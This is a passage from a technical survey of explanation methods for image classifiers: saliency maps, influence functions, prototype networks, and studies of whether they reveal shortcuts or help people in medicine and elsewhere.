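Like Geirhos and colleagues' theorem about synthesised images, this is a worst-case result, and the maps may work better on trained networks than on the functions in the proof. To address this, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for a simple family of functions, axⁿ − x with the coefficient a drawn at random, the sign of the credit is wrong in 25% to 50% of cases under certain conditions. They also tested ten networks for each of three image collections, changing single pixels by up to 10% of their range and checking whether the maps predicted the effect. Integrated gradients and SHAP did about as well as guessing.

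The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did too, though the theorem doesn't cover them, and they sometimes did much better on tables of data with only a few columns. The image experiments therefore don't show that completeness and linearity in particular cause the failures. They also use a task that people rarely use saliency maps for, since one pixel among hundreds or thousands usually has a tiny effect. The experiments leave open whether a map correctly identifies an influential region.

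The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient for small enough changes, because the gradient measures exactly how the score responds to them. In the example above, it is 0.6 for the first function and −1 for the second. For larger changes, the gradient is not guaranteed to be reliable, and nobody has proved when masking methods such as RISE are reliable.

Bilodeau and colleagues propose asking a precise question and answering it by running the network on altered inputs. To find out whether an X-ray classifier uses a watermark, for example, an investigator can randomly change the watermark many times and run the classifier on each version. Provided the score can't change faster than a known rate, any substantial effect must extend over a range of pixel values, so enough random changes will eventually include one in that range. For a watermark of ten pixels, they calculate that roughly 20,000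 runs would detect a change of more than 1% in the output with over 90% probability and no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so checking every possible change to a whole image is infeasible, but an investigator who already suspects the watermark can test only those pixels.

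## Training images and prototypes as explanations of a decision

If an X-ray classifier relies on a watermark, it learned to do so from training images that had one. Some exemplar methods therefore explain a single decision with training images. These may be images the network treats as similar to the one being classified, images that changed what it learned, or images whose parts it uses to compute the class score.

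### Nearest neighbours

To find a new image's nearest neighbours, an investigator runs every training image through the network, stores the activation vector from a late layer, and retrieves the images whose vectors are closest to the new image's vector. The result depends on the measure of closeness. Suppose the new image has the vector (2, 1), training image A has (2, 2) and training image B has (5, 1). A is closer by straight-line distance (1 versus 3), but B is closer by cosine similarity, which ignores vector length (0.96 versus 0.95).

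The network computes the class scores only from the vector in the layer before them, so images with nearly equal vectors in that layer must get nearly equal scores. An image's neighbours in that layer are therefore images that the network treats as similar to it. If the neighbours of an X-ray all come from one hospital, the investigator has a reason to suspect that the network relies on the hospital's watermark, though the images may share other properties.

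A training image's similarity to the input doesn't show that it caused the decision. Photographs taken after training ended can't have affected the weights, yet some may be more similar to the input than any training image is. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) gives an example using a logistic regression model trained to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s. A similarity measure based on pixel values counted every training 7 as support for classifying a new digit as a 7, but some training 7s had made the model less confident that the digit was a 7.

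A training image's effect on this model also depends on how badly the model fits it. Other things being equal, the effect is proportional to 1 minus the probability the model gives the correct label, so an image with a probability of 0.6 has 40 times the effect of one with 0.99. Koh and Liang compared raw pixels, not a deep network's activations, so their example doesn't show how often similarity and influence differ in deep networks.

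### Influence functions

Koh and Liang ask how a prediction would change if a particular training image had been absent. The direct way to find out is to remove the image and retrain, which takes 50,000 training runs to cover 50,000 images. Influence functions, a tool from statistics, estimate the answer from the trained model. Let L(z, θ) be the loss, or error, on image z with weights θ, and n the number of training images. The estimated change in the loss on a test image after removing z is

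(1/n) ∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

The gradient ∇L(z) describes how the loss on the training image z changes with the weights. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and measures how sharply that loss curves as the weights change. Multiplying the inverse of H by ∇L(z) gives how far the weights would move if the training image were removed, and the test image's gradient converts that movement into a change in the test image's loss. A positive result means that this loss would rise without the training image, so the training image helped.

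The mean of 1, 2 and 6 is a simple example. The mean is the number θ that minimises the average of ½(θ − z)² over the data points z, and here it is 3. The gradient for the 6 is 3 − 6 = −3 and the Hessian is 1, so the estimated change in θ from removing the 6 is (1/3) × (−3) = −1, which gives 2. The actual mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5.

The estimate is too small because H still includes the curvature contributed by the 6. Without the 6, the curvature is 2/3, and dividing −1 by 2/3 gives the correct change of −1.5. For a mean of n numbers, the true change is n/(n − 1) times the estimate, so the error is large for three numbers and negligible for 50,000. The error can remain large in models with many weights, where one example may contribute much of the curvature in some direction. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, report that influence functions tend to underestimate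 the effect of removals when a model has many parameters relative to its training examples, even in logistic regression. Their rescaled version predicts the effect much better with little extra computation.

The formula assumes that the weights minimise the training loss and that the loss is smooth and strictly convex, like a bowl with a single lowest point. Deep networks have many low points, ReLU makes their loss less smooth, and people often stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. The Hessian may then have no usable inverse, so researchers use damping, which adds a constant λ to the Hessian's diagonal. In the example, λ = 0.5 moves the estimate from 2 to 2.33, further from the true value. For a network with ten million weights, the Hessian would have 100 trillion entries. Koh and Liang avoid storing it by computing only its products with vectors.

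### Accuracy on deep networks

Koh and Liang found that influence estimates matched the results of retraining well for logistic regression, and they reported useful estimates for a small convolutional network. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested larger networks in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*. For a test image, they took the 40 training images with the highest estimated influence, removed each in turn, and continued training from the existing weights. The table gives the correlation between estimated and actual changes for the test image with the highest loss. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits.

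| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network (2,600 weights) | 0.95 | not tested |
| LeNet (44,000 weights) | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| VGG13 | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.24 | 0.46 |

Each correlation comes from a single test image and depends on which image is used. For an image with a typical loss, LeNet's correlation on MNIST was 0.28 instead of 0.83. The researchers had trained these networks with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Without weight decay, the small network's correlation fell to 0.41, although VGG13's on CIFAR-10 rose to 0.79.

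On ImageNet, the correlations for two test images were below 0.15. However, the retraining may have lowered them as much as errors in the estimates did. When Basu and colleagues trained the original network a little longer on all the images, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679, which could easily hide the effect of removing one image out of 1.2 million.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced most of the mismatch to differences between what retraining measures and what the influence-function formula calculates. Retraining starts from new random weights, while the formula describes a change near the existing ones, and damping keeps the weights even closer to them. Retraining can also improve a network that had not finished training, regardless of which image is removed.

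They therefore defined a different target, the proximal Bregman response function. To compute it, one starts from the trained network and raises the loss on the removed image while penalising changes to the weights and to the predictions on the training set. On MNIST, the influence estimates for a ResNet-20 had a correlation of 0.09 with retraining from scratch and 0.81 with this target. For a simpler network, the correlations were −0.55 and 0.98. Each comparison used only 20 removed images, so the exact values are uncertain, but the contrast appeared in all five networks.

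Bae and colleagues conclude that the estimates accurately answer a different question: how would the network's answer change if it were made to forget an image while otherwise changing as little as possible? The estimates are suitable for finding mislabelled images. When used to explain a decision, they can support the claim that forgetting an image in this way would change the network's answer, but not that a network trained without the image would have answered differently.

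### Randomness in training

Two training runs on the same images produce different networks, because the initial weights and the order of the images vary. Suppose removing an image raises a test loss by 0.01 on average, while the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05. The difference between one run with the image and one without then has a standard deviation of about 0.07, seven times the effect. Averaging 200 runs of each kind reduces this to 0.005.

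*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) found this pattern in a small network trained on a table of data about concrete. When single examples were removed, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was close to 0 for individual runs and approached 0.9 after averaging over hundreds of runs. Some methods predict poorly even with averaging. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a test on GPT-2 small, a language model, that removed 50 training examples one at a time and repeated everything with 50 random starts, for 2,550 runs in total. A method called LoGRA reached a correlation of 0.36.

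In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) instead fix the randomness and ask how one particular network would have turned out with different data but the same network initial weights and order of images. Each training image gets a weight, normally 1, that multiplies its loss. MAGIC computes the gradient of the final test loss with respect to these image weights by working backwards through every training step. This requires training to be smooth, meaning that small changes to the image weights have predictable effects, and some standard training procedures need adjusting to achieve this.

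Suppose training again estimates the mean of 1, 2 and 6, but starts at 0 and moves halfway to the mean at each step, first to 1.5 and then to 2.25, where it stops. The 6 contributes 0.5 × 6/3 = 1 in the first step, half of which remains after the second, and 0.5 × (6 − 1.5)/3 = 0.75 in the second step. Its total influence is 1.25, so the predicted result without it is 2.25 − 1.25 = 1. Repeating both steps with the weight of the 6 set to 0 gives 0.83. The method no longer requires training to have finished, but it still uses a linear approximation of the effect of removing an example.

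To test MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1% of CIFAR-10's training images, retrained a ResNet-9 on the rest, and compared the losses MAGIC predicted for test images with the actual losses. The average rank correlation was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. Explaining each test image takes three to five times as much computation as training the network.

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with ten random starts and tried to reduce the computation required. One backward pass can compute the influences on a weighted sum of many test losses. The paper's method, SPELL, chooses a few such sums, computes the influences on them, and uses these to estimate the influences on each test image. The table gives rank correlations for 500 test images.

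| Method | Backward passes through training | 1% of images removed | 5% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Randomly chosen sums | 50 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

MAGIC's accuracy is much higher than the earlier figures, but these tests removed random groups of at least 500 images, whereas an explanation usually shows the few images with the highest scores. If the effects of images simply added up, the correlation for random groups would equal the correlation between the estimated and true effects of single images. The drop from 0.91 to 0.78 indicates that effects add up less well as the groups grow. A score also applies only to the training run it came from, and *MathaMAGICal* (2026) warns that rankings may not carry over to another random start.

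### What an influential image explains

Even an accurate influence score doesn't show which property of the training image mattered. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested this on language models, using grammatical constructions and facts. They trained one model on all the text and another without the sentences that contained a given property, to confirm that the first had learned the property from those sentences. They then checked whether three influence methods picked out the same sentences. On average, the highest-scoring sentences were relevant, but they didn't always contain the property. A sentence can score highly because it shares something else with the test sentence.

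A training image may affect a network's decisions through details that people can't see. Koh and Liang used influence functions to alter training images so slightly that people couldn't see the difference, but this changed the trained network's answers on test images. Someone shown one of these training images as an explanation wouldn't find the reason in its visible content.

Sindlinger and colleagues note that removing one image at a time can also miss the effects of groups. If the training set contains twenty near-identical photographs of a dog, removing one changes little because the network can learn the same thing from the others. Each photograph gets a score near zero, although removing all twenty might change the answer. Covering one pixel of the two-pixel image (1, 1) fails for the same reason.

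### Prototype networks

Prototype networks compute their class scores by comparing the image with stored examples, so there is no need to estimate which examples influenced the decision. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced one such network, ProtoPNet, in *This Looks Like That*.

1. A convolutional network turns a 224-by-224 image into a 7-by-7 grid with a vector at each of its 49 positions.
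2. For each stored prototype p, the network computes the squared distance d² = ‖v − p‖² to the vector v at every position.
3. It converts the distances into similarities, which are high when the distance is small, and keeps the highest one for each prototype.
4. It multiplies these similarities by learned weights and adds them up to get the score of each class.

One function that converts distances this way is log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a small constant. Suppose the grid is 2 by 2, its vectors have two numbers each, ε is 0.0001, and the prototype is (0.9, 0.2).

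| Position | Vector | d² | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| top left | (0.8, 0.3) | 0.02 | 3.93 |
| top right | (0.1, 0.9) | 1.13 | 0.63 |
| bottom left | (0.5, 0.2) | 0.16 | 1.98 |
| bottom right | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.49 | 1.11 |

The prototype's similarity to the image is 3.93. With a weight of 1 for the class "sparrow", it adds 3.93 to that class's score.

During training, ProtoPNet replaces each prototype with the vector of the nearest training patch from the same class, so every prototype corresponds to a piece of a real photograph. The network needs only class labels, not labelled parts. To explain a decision, it combines a saliency map with an exemplar by enlarging the grid of similarities into a heat map of the new image and displaying it beside the training patch. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives the example of a bird classified as a clay-colored sparrow because its head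 and wing bars look like those in stored patches. Chen, Li and colleagues report accuracy comparable to that of similar networks without prototypes.

The similarities and weights fully account for the last step of the computation, so the explanation is faithful to that step by design. It doesn't explain how the convolutional layers produced the vectors.

### Whether the patches really look alike

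Hoffmann and colleagues objected in 2021 that two patches can be similar in the network's space without looking alike to a person. A viewer who sees two birds' heads side by side will probably assume that the network matched their shape, but it may have matched their colour, their sharpness or something the viewer can't see. The vectors come from the layers of an ordinary convolutional network, which tiny changes to an image can mislead. In the example above, if an invisible change to the image moved the top-left vector from (0.8, 0.3) to (0.2, 0.2), the highest similarity would drop from 3.93 to 1.98. The explanation's arithmetic would still be correct, but "this looks like that" would not describe what the network had compared.

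*Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues, 2023) raises a separate objection about location. In existing designs, the vector at a given position can depend on the whole image, as it can in Grad-CAM's grids, even though the heat map suggests that the prototype matched one small part. The paper's own design, PixPNet, limits receptive fields so that each vector depends on a small region. This makes the marked region more trustworthy but doesn't show what the network matched there.

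Other designs try to show more directly what a match means. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds a separate step that explains ProtoPNet's prototypes after training. One way is to change a single property of a patch at a time. If altering the colours lowers the similarity from 3.93 to 1 and distorting the shape barely changes it, the match depends mainly on colour. *This Looks Like Those*, cited in *This looks like what?* (2025), illustrates prototypical concepts with multiple visualisations. Several patches that share a shape but differ in colour are harder to misread than one patch, although they can still share something that a viewer overlooks. *LucidPPN* (2024) also aims to make prototypical parts unambiguous to users.

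A class's prototypes often repeat the same part. Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025) address this in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* by clustering features from large pretrained vision models to form the prototypes. A bird's prototypes should then cover its head, wings and tail instead of showing the head three times. They also propose scores for how distinct and how comprehensive the parts are. But the clusters still depend on distances in a network's feature space, so Hoffmann and colleagues' objection applies to them too, unless tests with people show that the pretrained features group patches as people would.

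## What the methods have found, and whether they help people

In a well-known case, saliency maps revealed that a classifier recognised horses by a photographer's tag. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a deep network with a Fisher vector model, which applies a linear classifier to image features that engineers designed. Both were tested on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes, and their scores gave no reason to suspect either. For horses, average precision (a measure of how well a model ranks images with horses above the rest) was 81.6% for the deep network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector model.

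The layer-wise relevance propagation map for the deep network marked the horse and its rider, while the map for the Fisher vector model marked mainly the lower left corner, which contained a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. Researchers had used the collection as a benchmark for years without noticing the tags.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then tested the suspicion by editing images. When they removed the tag from a photograph of a horse, the Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse, but the deep network's answer hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector model classified it as a horse. Researchers call this behaviour "Clever Hans", after a horse that seemed to understand language but was responding to his questioners' facial expressions (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*,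 2024).

The deep network also learned a shortcut, using plain blue padding as evidence for the aeroplane class. The researchers had made photographs square by repeating the pixels at their borders, and for aeroplanes this padding was mostly plain blue. They missed the shortcut when they looked through maps for all 20 classes, and found it only with SpRAy, a method that groups a class's maps by similar patterns so that a person can review a few from each group. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed the finding.

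In medicine, shortcuts often involve the hospital or its equipment. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, cite a network trained to detect hip fractures in X-rays that relied on the type of scanner. A scanner can predict fractures if, for example, the emergency department has its own machine. Chest X-ray classifiers often do worse at new hospitals, partly because they learn shortcuts specific to a site or to the way it takes images, according to Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*

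### Planted shortcuts

Published discoveries don't show how often the methods miss a shortcut. To study this, Adebayo and colleagues planted shortcuts in three collections of images: knee X-rays, photographs of dogs, and hand X-rays that the network had to sort into five groups by bone age. They added a hospital tag reading "MGH", vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

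They then checked that the networks had learned the shortcut by adding the cue to images that a network had assigned to other classes and counting how often its answer switched to the class with the cue. They used networks that switched more than 85% of the time as shortcut networks, and those that switched less than 10% of the time, for every cue and class, as normal ones.

The table gives results for the tag on hand X-rays. Each number measures how similar two images are. Adebayo and colleagues regard 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

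| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network on tagged images, with a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network on tagged images, with a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Shortcut and normal networks on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The maps marked the tag when the network relied on it, but they also marked it, only somewhat less clearly, when the network ignored it. The sharp edges of the letters may be the reason, since edges can appear even in the maps of untrained networks. So an investigator who suspects a tag and sees it highlighted still needs to remove it and run the network again. None of the methods reliably revealed when a network relied on background blur.

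The last row of the table covers the case where an investigator doesn't know about the tag and has only images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal the shortcut in this case. The similarities are low for every method except guided backpropagation, so the two networks' maps did differ. But a map can't mark a tag that isn't in the image, and two normal networks might also have quite different maps.

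This situation is harder than the one Lapuschkin and colleagues faced. If a fifth of horse photographs have a tag, a random sample of 20 has about a 99% chance of including at least one tagged photograph. The investigator would then only have to notice what the map marked.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. One group received a hint about possible shortcuts and the other didn't. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, influential training images, results from TCAV or no explanation. TCAV measures how strongly a class score depends on a concept the user defined beforehand. The table shows the median answers.

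| Explanation | Normal network, no hint | Normal network, hint | Shortcut network, no hint | Shortcut network, hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only people who had both TCAV and the hint tended to reject the shortcut network. Without a hint, people shown SmoothGrad maps gave median ratings of 3 to the shortcut network and 4 to the normal one, while people with no explanation gave both a 4. The maps apparently made people less enthusiastic about the shortcut network, but not enough to reject it. People shown influential images gave a neutral answer whether or not the network was defective.

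*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of the conclusion, arguing that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown shortcuts. Even if a defective network's explanations differ measurably from a sound network's, people still have to notice the difference and understand what it means.

Prototype networks display every prototype they compare an image with, so a patient reviewer can look through the prototypes for shortcuts. For *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025), researchers planted coloured patches in photographs of birds and trained a ProtoPNet on them. Already knowing what to look for, they examined all 1,509 prototypes and found 27 that clearly showed a planted patch. Someone who looked at a random 50 would have had roughly a 40% chance of seeing none of the 27.

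### Predicting the classifier's answer

Fewer than 1% of papers on explainable AI test their explanations with people, according to *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026). In its pilot study, 33 participants saw explanations from the paper's own network, which processes each part of an object in isolation, and from two other part-based methods. Participants predicted the network's decision and identified the true class most often with the new network's explanations. Their confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones most clearly with these explanations, though the difference was significant against only one of the other methods (p = 0.02).

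The same paper tested whether other part-based and prototype-based transformers used only the regions their explanations showed. The networks lost most of their accuracy when they processed those regions in isolation, which supports the objection that a prototype match can depend on the whole image. The study of 33 people is small, but its result fits the idea that explanations are more useful for prediction when they are faithful.

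In a much larger study, *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested saliency maps with 1,150 people recruited online. Participants first saw images with the classifier's answers and saliency maps, then predicted its answers to new images without maps. Because the test had no maps that could give the answers away, participants had to learn a rule. One control group saw no maps, and another saw maps of what was visually conspicuous in each image, which did not depend on the classifier.

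The study covered three tasks. In the first, the classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the background. In the second, it classified leaves, which is hard for people without training. The third used ImageNet photographs, half of which the classifier had misclassified. The table gives accuracy averaged over three sessions; guessing would give 50%.

| Map shown in training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | ImageNet |
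|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Map unrelated to the classifier | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Gradient | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

Grad-CAM raised accuracy by 21 percentage points for huskies and wolves and by 7 for leaves, but it didn't help on ImageNet, probably because a map shows where the evidence is but not what it is. Location was enough to reveal that the husky-wolf classifier used the background. When a classifier mistakes one object for another, the map may correctly mark the object without showing why the classifier confused the two. Colin and colleagues also found that the usual automatic measures of faithfulness, such as deletion tests, didn't predict which methods would help people.

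### Judging whether the classifier is right

People who use a classifier often need to know whether to believe a particular answer. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) added saliency maps to another kind of explanation in a small study with experts. Accuracy was 81.7% with the maps and 75% without them, but the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.09). *EPIC* (2025) tested prototype explanations and found that people recognised the classifier's correct answers better than chance but had difficulty identifying the wrong ones.

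Some studies measure only people's opinions. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether a map gave enough information and whether it made them trust the classification. High ratings would show that people find the maps convincing, but not that their trust is justified.

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones, with nearly 1,000 participants and four methods: Grad-CAM, ProtoPNet and two other networks designed to be interpretable. In one task, participants saw an answer with its explanation and rated their confidence that the answer was right. They found 60% of the explanations for wrong answers convincing. In the other task, they saw explanations for four possible answers to the same image and had to pick the correct one. *HIVE* hid the class names so that participants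 couldn't rely on what they already knew.

Kim and colleagues report that participants answered correctly only 40% of the time on the second task, where guessing would give 25%. If people knew the answer in some cases and guessed in the rest, they knew it in about one case in five. Participants still preferred a classifier with explanations, and would have switched to one without them only if it had been 6 to 11 percentage points more accurate.

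An explanation can be convincing and faithful even when the network's answer is wrong. If a network confuses two species of sparrow because of their heads, an accurate map will highlight the head, just as it would for a correct answer. Participants mistakenly took a sensible-looking map as evidence that the answer was right.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE hides the strength of each prototype match and divides prototypes by class, so people don't follow the network's procedure. Kim and colleagues simplified the explanations because pilot participants found the full versions overwhelming. Their results therefore apply to explanations that ordinary users can manage, and may underestimate what a specialist could learn from the full versions.

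In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 lay people whether a classifier's label was correct. Everyone saw the image, the label and the classifier's confidence. Most also saw either a heat map or the three nearest training images from the predicted class. One of the heat maps came from a program that marks the most conspicuous object without using the classifier.

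| Added explanation | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Masks of fixed area | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Most conspicuous object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the nearest neighbours helped people significantly more than Grad-CAM, and the heat maps were no better than marking the conspicuous object. The pattern was similar for eleven machine-learning researchers, who averaged 76.7% with neighbours and 68.0% with Grad-CAM. For dog breeds, both the neighbours and the masks made people perform significantly worse. Lay people can see that a bird doesn't resemble the examples of its supposed class, but few can tell similar dog breeds apart.

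The mix of images affected these results. Two thirds of the labels in the study were wrong, partly because Nguyen and colleagues had created adversarial images. Someone who always answered "wrong" would have scored about 67%, more than any group achieved on dogs. Explanations generally made people accept labels more often, which lowers accuracy when most labels are wrong. Nguyen and colleagues also estimated accuracy for ordinary photographs, with no adversarial images. On ImageNet, confidence alone gave 84.8%, and heat maps raised this to as much as 88.8%. For dogs, accepting or rejecting labels automatically by confidence gave 81.1%. People with neighbours did slightly better, at 82.9%, and people with heat maps did worse.

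### Comparing maps with radiologists' markings

Medical researchers often judge saliency maps by whether they mark the same areas a doctor would. The CheXlocalize benchmark, which Saporta, Rajpurkar and colleagues published in 2022, compared seven saliency methods with radiologists on ten findings in chest X-rays. All seven located the findings less well than the radiologists did, as The Decoder's *Clinical AI* reports. The team suspected that the maps' coarseness was partly to blame. When a 14-by-14 map is enlarged to fit an X-ray 2,000 pixels wide, each cell becomes about 143 pixels wide.

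Chapagai and colleagues used this benchmark in 2026 with newly trained networks. For 520 findings, they checked whether the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map lay inside the area that radiologists had outlined. It did for 57.5% of findings with a convolutional network and 38.1% with a vision transformer. When other radiologists were asked to mark the most representative point, their point was inside the outline 88.8% of the time.

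A map that misses the lesion may be wrong about the network, or it may correctly show that the network ignores the lesion. *AttributionLab* (2023) makes the same point about objects in photographs. Comparing the map with a radiologist's outline can't settle which is true, because the outline shows where the disease is, not what the network computed.

Suppose an X-ray has two pixels, x₁ showing a lesion and x₂ showing a hospital tag, and both equal 1. One network's score is x₁ and another's is x₂. A map that marks only the tag is wrong about the first network and right about the second, though it misses the lesion in both cases. Removing the lesion distinguishes the networks, because the first score falls to 0 and the second stays at 1. This test can also fail when evidence is redundant, as in the two-pixel classifier from the opening section.

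### Maps of dense breasts

Jaheen (2026) tried to separate these causes in an audit of mammography, *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* Dense breast tissue looks white on a mammogram, as many lesions do, and can hide a cancer. Jaheen examined whether saliency maps also locate cancers less well in dense breasts, using 1,345 images with cancer from 751 patients, three types of convolutional network and three saliency methods. Each network was trained to distinguish malignant from benign lesions, and its saliency maps were made only for images of patients it hadn't seen in training.

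One score was whether the brightest point of a map lay within 5 millimetres of the lesion. For Grad-CAM, it did in 44% of dense-breast images and 58% of the others. The other score, energy lift, compares how much saliency each pixel receives inside and outside the lesion:

energy lift = log₂[(saliency per pixel inside) / (saliency per pixel outside)].

If a lesion covers 2% of the breast and receives 8% of the saliency, the ratio is (0.08/0.02)/(0.92/0.98) ≈ 4.3, so the lift is about 2.1 bits. A uniform map has a lift of 0 bits whatever the size of the lesion.

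The mix of cancers also differed between the two groups. Calcifications, clusters of tiny calcium specks, made up 58.7% of the lesions in dense breasts and 31.8% in the others. The maps were much worse at locating calcifications than at locating solid masses, so Jaheen adjusted for lesion type, size and other differences. A negative gap in the table means the maps were worse in dense breasts.

| Method | Gap in energy lift, unadjusted | Adjusted | Gap in hits per 100 cancers, unadjusted | Adjusted |
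|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | −0.86 | −0.15 | −14.1 | −7.6 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.62 | +0.10 | −10.4 | −3.7 |
| Occlusion | −1.27 | −0.56 | −12.7 | −6.8 |

In the main test, only occlusion still showed a significant gap in energy lift after adjustment, and most of that gap came from one of the three networks. When Jaheen adjusted each method separately, all three gaps were around −0.2 and none was significant. The adjustment may remove part of a real effect, because density can influence which cancers doctors find.

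Three controls help to explain the unadjusted gaps. To control for the image itself, Jaheen mapped small spots that stand out from their surroundings, without using a classifier. The lift of these maps was 0.44 bits lower in dense breasts, so lesions there are less conspicuous. All three saliency methods had larger gaps, but only occlusion's was significantly larger after correction for multiple tests.

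He tested the saliency methods with random numbers in place of the trained weights. The gap disappeared for Grad-CAM, and also for integrated gradients, which he tested on only one network. The gap these methods show therefore depends on the learned weights.

To test the classifier, he filled each lesion with surrounding tissue and compared the drop in score with the drop from filling areas of the same shape elsewhere. The networks relied less on lesions in dense breasts, both before and after adjustment. Some maps that missed a cancer may therefore have accurately shown that the classifier made little use of it. The networks were also less accurate in dense breasts. The audit used digitised film, and every image contained a lesion that a radiologist had already found, so the gaps could differ in screening.

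### Whether maps reveal errors at a new hospital

Chapagai and colleagues tested whether maps could warn doctors that a particular answer is wrong. They trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital and evaluated them there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions, and between 47% and 66% of the findings they reported were false positives.

Each map's score was the share of its total that fell inside the chest, divided by the share of the image that the chest covered. A map with 90% of its total in a chest that fills 60% of the image scores 1.5. By chance, a correct report would have a higher score than a wrong one 50% of the time. With the convolutional network's Grad-CAM maps, this happened 48% of the time at the original hospital, 49% at Stanford and 62% in Hanoi. The network's confidence did better at all three, with 65%, 61% and 69%.

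Combining the model's confidence with how concentrated its saliency map was didn't help detect errors. After adjusting for confidence, predictions with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong at the original hospital but more often right in Hanoi, so a rule fitted at the first site made error detection worse in Hanoi. Chapagai and colleagues suspect that much of this reversal arose because the mix of findings differed between the sites.

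Their score is coarse, because a map that marks the healthy lung instead of the diseased one still falls inside the chest. The study also had no human readers, and a radiologist might notice errors that the score misses. But as an automatic warning, the map was clearly worse than the network's confidence. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the convolutional network's positive reports were false. Keeping the half with the highest confidence reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps reduced it only to 50.3%.

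## Why learned representations need to be understood

In Chapagai and colleagues' study, a network's confidence was a better indicator of errors than its saliency maps were. Someone who only wants to know which answers to doubt may therefore have little reason to look inside a network. The reasons to look inside come from other aims, which call for different kinds of understanding.

### Four grades of understanding

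Suppose a classifier recognises cars partly by their wheels. "Understanding" it could mean any of four things.

| Grade | What a person can do | In the example | Methods that aim at it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating | point to what mattered | mark the area around the wheel | saliency maps |
| Naming | describe what the network responds to | say "wheels" and not "dark circles" | exemplars |
| Predicting | tell in advance how the network will respond to a new image | expect a lower score when snow hides the wheels | neither directly, though people can try to predict with either |
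| Intervening | change the network's behaviour in an intended way | switch off the wheel feature and see the car score fall | neither, though exemplars can suggest what to change |

Colin and colleagues point out that a feature may fire in a predictable place but be hard to describe, or be easy to name but hard to locate. But across their six models, the scores for clicking on the right place and for describing the feature correlated at 0.84.

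The grades aren't strictly ordered either. People can predict a unit's response by elimination without being able to name what excites it, and anyone can change a network by retraining it without understanding it. An intervention is evidence of understanding only if the explanation predicted its effect. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gives an example in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its language models, and the model began to bring up the bridge even in unrelated conversations. The result supports the feature's name, and it also shows that an intervention can have effects well outside the cases that suggested the name.

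### What test accuracy can't separate

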